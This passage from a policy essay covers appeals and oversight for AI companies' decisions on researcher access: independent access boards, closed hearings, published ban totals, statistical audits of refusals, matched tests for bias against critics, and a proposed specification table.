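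People who aren't satisfied with the second review can also go to the European Ombudsman, who is outside the institution and can read the file and recommend a different answer. In 2024 the Ombudsman opened 115 inquiries involving the Commission in which access to documents was an issue.

### An independent access board

The best-known proposal for taking these decisions away from AI companies comes from the 2024 safe harbour plan by Longpre and colleagues, who suggested that companies let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organisation would receive its own traceable keys to the model and answer for any misuse of them. Longpre and colleagues recommended a pilot through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and models with researchers. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary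 for research on its social media data.

They proposed that companies unwilling to give up that much control could instead keep making the decisions, but would have to follow written criteria, meet a deadline and give reasons. Researchers would register their plans in advance, including any topics the usage policy forbids. If a company suspended a registered researcher, an impartial reviewer would ideally hear the appeal within, for example, 30 days.

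Under the first plan, a company could choose only a few partners and leave out critical ones. The proposal therefore called for the national programme to help pick the partners. Making partners answer for misuse creates another problem. A university that could lose its keys over one researcher's misuse has good reason to reject anyone unusual, and might become more cautious than the company.

Later proposals kept the idea of outside reviewers. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues argued in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that outside reviewers could help companies handle more applications. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) fast-track appeals for researchers and an independently run access programme that policymakers would create.

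Boards like this already work in other fields. France's committee on statistical secrecy handles about 750 requests a year and gives researchers access to 579 sources of government data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Researchers can apply to one committee instead of many agencies. The committee is now considering broader permissions with continuous checks on how researchers use the data, which might also suit long AI projects.

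A medical framework shows how to handle expertise and conflicts of interest. *Technical specification of a framework for the collection of clinical images* (2025) requires at least one clinical and one technical adviser to assess each request for patient data. Advisers declare any conflict with the applicant, and an administrator replaces those who have one. However, appeals go to the committee's own chair, so a rejected applicant never gets a fully independent second opinion.

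The EU's procedure for internal platform data is closer to what AI researchers want, because a regulator decides whether a platform must share data it may want to withhold. However, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 but had not yet received any data. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* explains some of the difficulty for the Irish regulator, which has to judge complex confidentiality disputes and monitor access after granting it. An AI board would have to do the same work in less time.

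### A closed hearing

Some refusals rest on evidence that even a trusted board can't share with the requester. Suppose a government blocks an evaluator because of an intelligence report that one of its staff met a foreign agent in Vienna on 3 March. In a closed hearing, a judge and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate in Britain, would read the report. The advocate would argue the evaluator's side but normally couldn't discuss the secret evidence with anyone there, and so couldn't ask whether the employee had receipts showing they were in Manchester that day.

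British courts have sometimes required the government to disclose a summary of its secret evidence. In *AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that terrorism suspects whose movements were strictly controlled had to learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. But in *Tariq* (2011), which concerned an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, the Supreme Court held that the government didn't always have to disclose that much. The case of an AI evaluator whose request was refused would probably be closer to *Tariq*, since the evaluator's liberty isn't at stake.

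Surveillance oversight gives some evidence of what closed review can achieve. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence agencies and can examine secret material without showing it to the complainant. It first ruled against the agencies in February 2015, more than 14 years after it was set up. The tribunal found that their rules for receiving data from American surveillance programmes had been unlawful because the public knew too little about them. It also found that the government had fixed this by disclosing a summary of the rules during the case.

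The ruling shows that a reviewer can get secret criteria partly published without revealing any operation. The long wait for it may mean that the agencies behaved lawfully in nearly every earlier case, or that complainants couldn't make their case without seeing the evidence. For AI, closed hearings are worth the expense mainly when a government relies on classified evidence, because a company could usually show its secrets to a board under a confidentiality agreement.

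### What published totals can show

Even without a reviewer, a company can publish how many requests it receives, grants and refuses. Few do this well. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Nine published at least one eligibility criterion, but seven reported nothing about how much researchers used their access or what resulted.

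Researchers can't always use the access they are awarded. Lavinda, a chemist, received a 25-seat workspace from an AI provider and asked the university's IT department to approve it, as university policy required. After 18 days the only response was an automated ticket. Lavinda therefore suggests that programmes report how many awards lead to any use, which would keep a company from counting an unused account as research access.

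Anthropic already publishes some totals for banned accounts. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, gives Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from about 4.2% to 3.3%.

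The figures above don't establish that about 96% of the bans were right, because only around one banned user in thirty appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, which may include many accounts that nobody would bother to defend. The figures also don't separate researchers from other users, so if Anthropic had wrongly banned 200 jailbreak researchers, the totals would not reveal it.

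Breaking the totals down by type of requester would fix this. A company could count academics, independent researchers, nonprofits and commercial testers separately, merging groups so small that readers could identify someone. If it approved 60% of commercial testers and 15% of independent researchers, outsiders would at least know to ask why. The company might have a good explanation, such as weaker security among people who work alone.

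### Auditing a sample of refusals

To find out how often refusals are wrong, someone has to read the files. Suppose a company refused 2,000 applications last year, and an auditor draws 150 at random. The auditor reads each file in full and checks whether the company applied its own criteria correctly. At half an hour per file, this takes 75 hours.

Even if the auditor finds no mistakes, there may be some in the files nobody read. But if 2% of all the refusals had been wrong, the chance of drawing 150 correct ones would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the refusals, or 40 cases, were wrong.

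Now suppose that 12 of the 150 refusals, or 8%, were wrong. The best estimate for the whole year is then 160 wrong refusals. Because a sample can contain unusually many or few errors by chance, the estimate needs a range. The 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%, or 93 to 269 cases. Even the low end would justify asking the company to reopen its files.

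A random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If independent researchers made up 100 of the 2,000 refusals, only seven or eight of them would be in the sample. The auditor should draw extra files from groups that have reason to fear bias.

The auditor should also read some approvals. Suppose a company refuses critics' requests because of small gaps in the paperwork but approves everyone else's requests with the same gaps. Each refusal would look correct on its own, and the auditor would discover the double standard only by comparing the refusals with the approvals.

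Neither pile includes researchers who chose not to apply. Researchers told the Commission that colleagues hadn't applied to X because they expected to waste their time. A company known for rejecting critics might therefore have no questionable refusals on file, because critics have stopped applying. To find these cases, an auditor would have to survey researchers who might have applied.

A sample of refused applications also leaves out people whose access the company limited without telling them, because they never received a refusal. Such a sample would have missed Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5. To find these cases, the auditor needs records of when safeguards changed a model's answers and should draw a separate sample from them.

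These checks depend on the company handing over complete files. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose levels of assurance for audits of AI companies' safety and security. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the researchers considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They also call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body to supervise auditors. An audit of refusals would need the same protections, because a company that can choose its testers could choose its auditor in the same way.

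### Testing for bias against critics

Staff may treat a company's critics worse than other applicants even if an auditor finds no written rule against them. A matched test can reveal this. The tester prepares 40 pairs of applications with equivalent qualifications, projects and security. The only difference is that one applicant in each pair has publicly criticised the company.

Suppose both applicants get the same result in 30 of 40 pairs. Those pairs don't show which side the company favours. In the other ten, only one applicant succeeds, and the critic fails in nine of them.

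If criticism made no difference, each of those ten pairs would be like a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 11 have at least nine heads and 11 have at least nine tails, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02. This exact two-sided p-value is fairly strong evidence that criticism mattered. Critics lost nine of the 40 pairs and won one, so they did worse by 20 percentage points overall.

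A less one-sided result would be hard to interpret. If the critic had lost in seven of the ten pairs and won in three, the p-value would be about 0.34, although critics would still have done worse by ten percentage points. The company shouldn't present such a result as proof of fairness.

The test also works badly when a company refuses almost everyone. At X's acceptance rate of 4.7%, nearly every pair would end in two refusals. If the decisions were independent, only about four of the 40 pairs would differ, and even if the critic was the one refused in all four, the p-value would be 0.125. The tester would need several times as many pairs.

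Investigators used this method for the US housing department's 2012 study, running more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black renters learned of roughly 11% fewer available homes than equally qualified white renters. A single renter could rarely have noticed the difference, much as a rejected researcher can't see how the company treated other applicants.

Testing an AI company this way raises harder questions of consent and deception. Invented applicants take up staff time that real applicants need. The tester may also need false identity documents, which could be illegal and would probably trigger fraud checks, so the tester would learn little about how criticism affects decisions. If a fake applicant to a cybersecurity programme succeeded, the tester would have access to a dangerous model under a false name.

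The company could solve most of these problems by agreeing to let an auditor insert test applications after the identity check, at some point during the next year. Staff would know that tests happen but not which applications are tests. One person outside the screening team would cancel any approval before access began. The auditor would vary the wording of the two applications in each pair and submit them weeks apart, so that nobody noticed they were similar.

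Asking for consent also warns the company, which might then treat critics better for a year. A long and unpredictable test period makes that harder to keep up. If a company refused to take part, researchers could compare their real applications instead. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory already tracks researchers' correspondence with platforms. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reports that none of the applicants to X whose correspondence it tracks had received direct access. Comparing real applications involves no deception, but the applicants differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of criticism.

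The tracker may be useful again soon. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to rebuild its vetting so that "eligible researchers are not excluded in error", but it didn't disclose how the new process would work. Samuel concludes that researchers can learn this only by applying.

### A short specification

A company could use the middle column of this table for access requests, and a regulator could use the right-hand column for requests to investigate or test. The deadlines are suggestions, chosen to fit testing schedules.

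| Element | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Publish every criterion; give dated copies of confidential thresholds to an outside reviewer | Publish its priorities; give confidential thresholds to an ombudsman or court on request |
| Deadline | 30 days, or five working days for pre-release access; silence counts as refusal | 30 days for a first answer; silence counts as refusal |
| Reasons | At least one specific code, plus a sentence on what to change where this is safe | The same, plus the facts it relied on unless they are secret |
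| Review | One appeal to someone outside the screening team, then to a board that the company doesn't appoint | One internal appeal, then a court or tribunal, with a closed hearing for classified evidence |
| Power | The board can order a new decision within ten days | The court or tribunal can order a new decision |
| Totals | Every six months: requests, approvals, refusals, withdrawals and reversals, by type of requester and code | The same for its own decisions |
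| Checks | A yearly audit of refusals, approvals and unannounced limits; a matched test every two years | The same audit, by a public auditor |

The board in this version can make a company decide again but can't force it to hand over a model. The published totals would show how often the company gave the same answer. A regulator with power over AI companies could make the middle column compulsory and appoint the board and the auditor itself. If a company had only 50 refusals a year, an auditor could read them all in 25 hours and wouldn't need to sample them.
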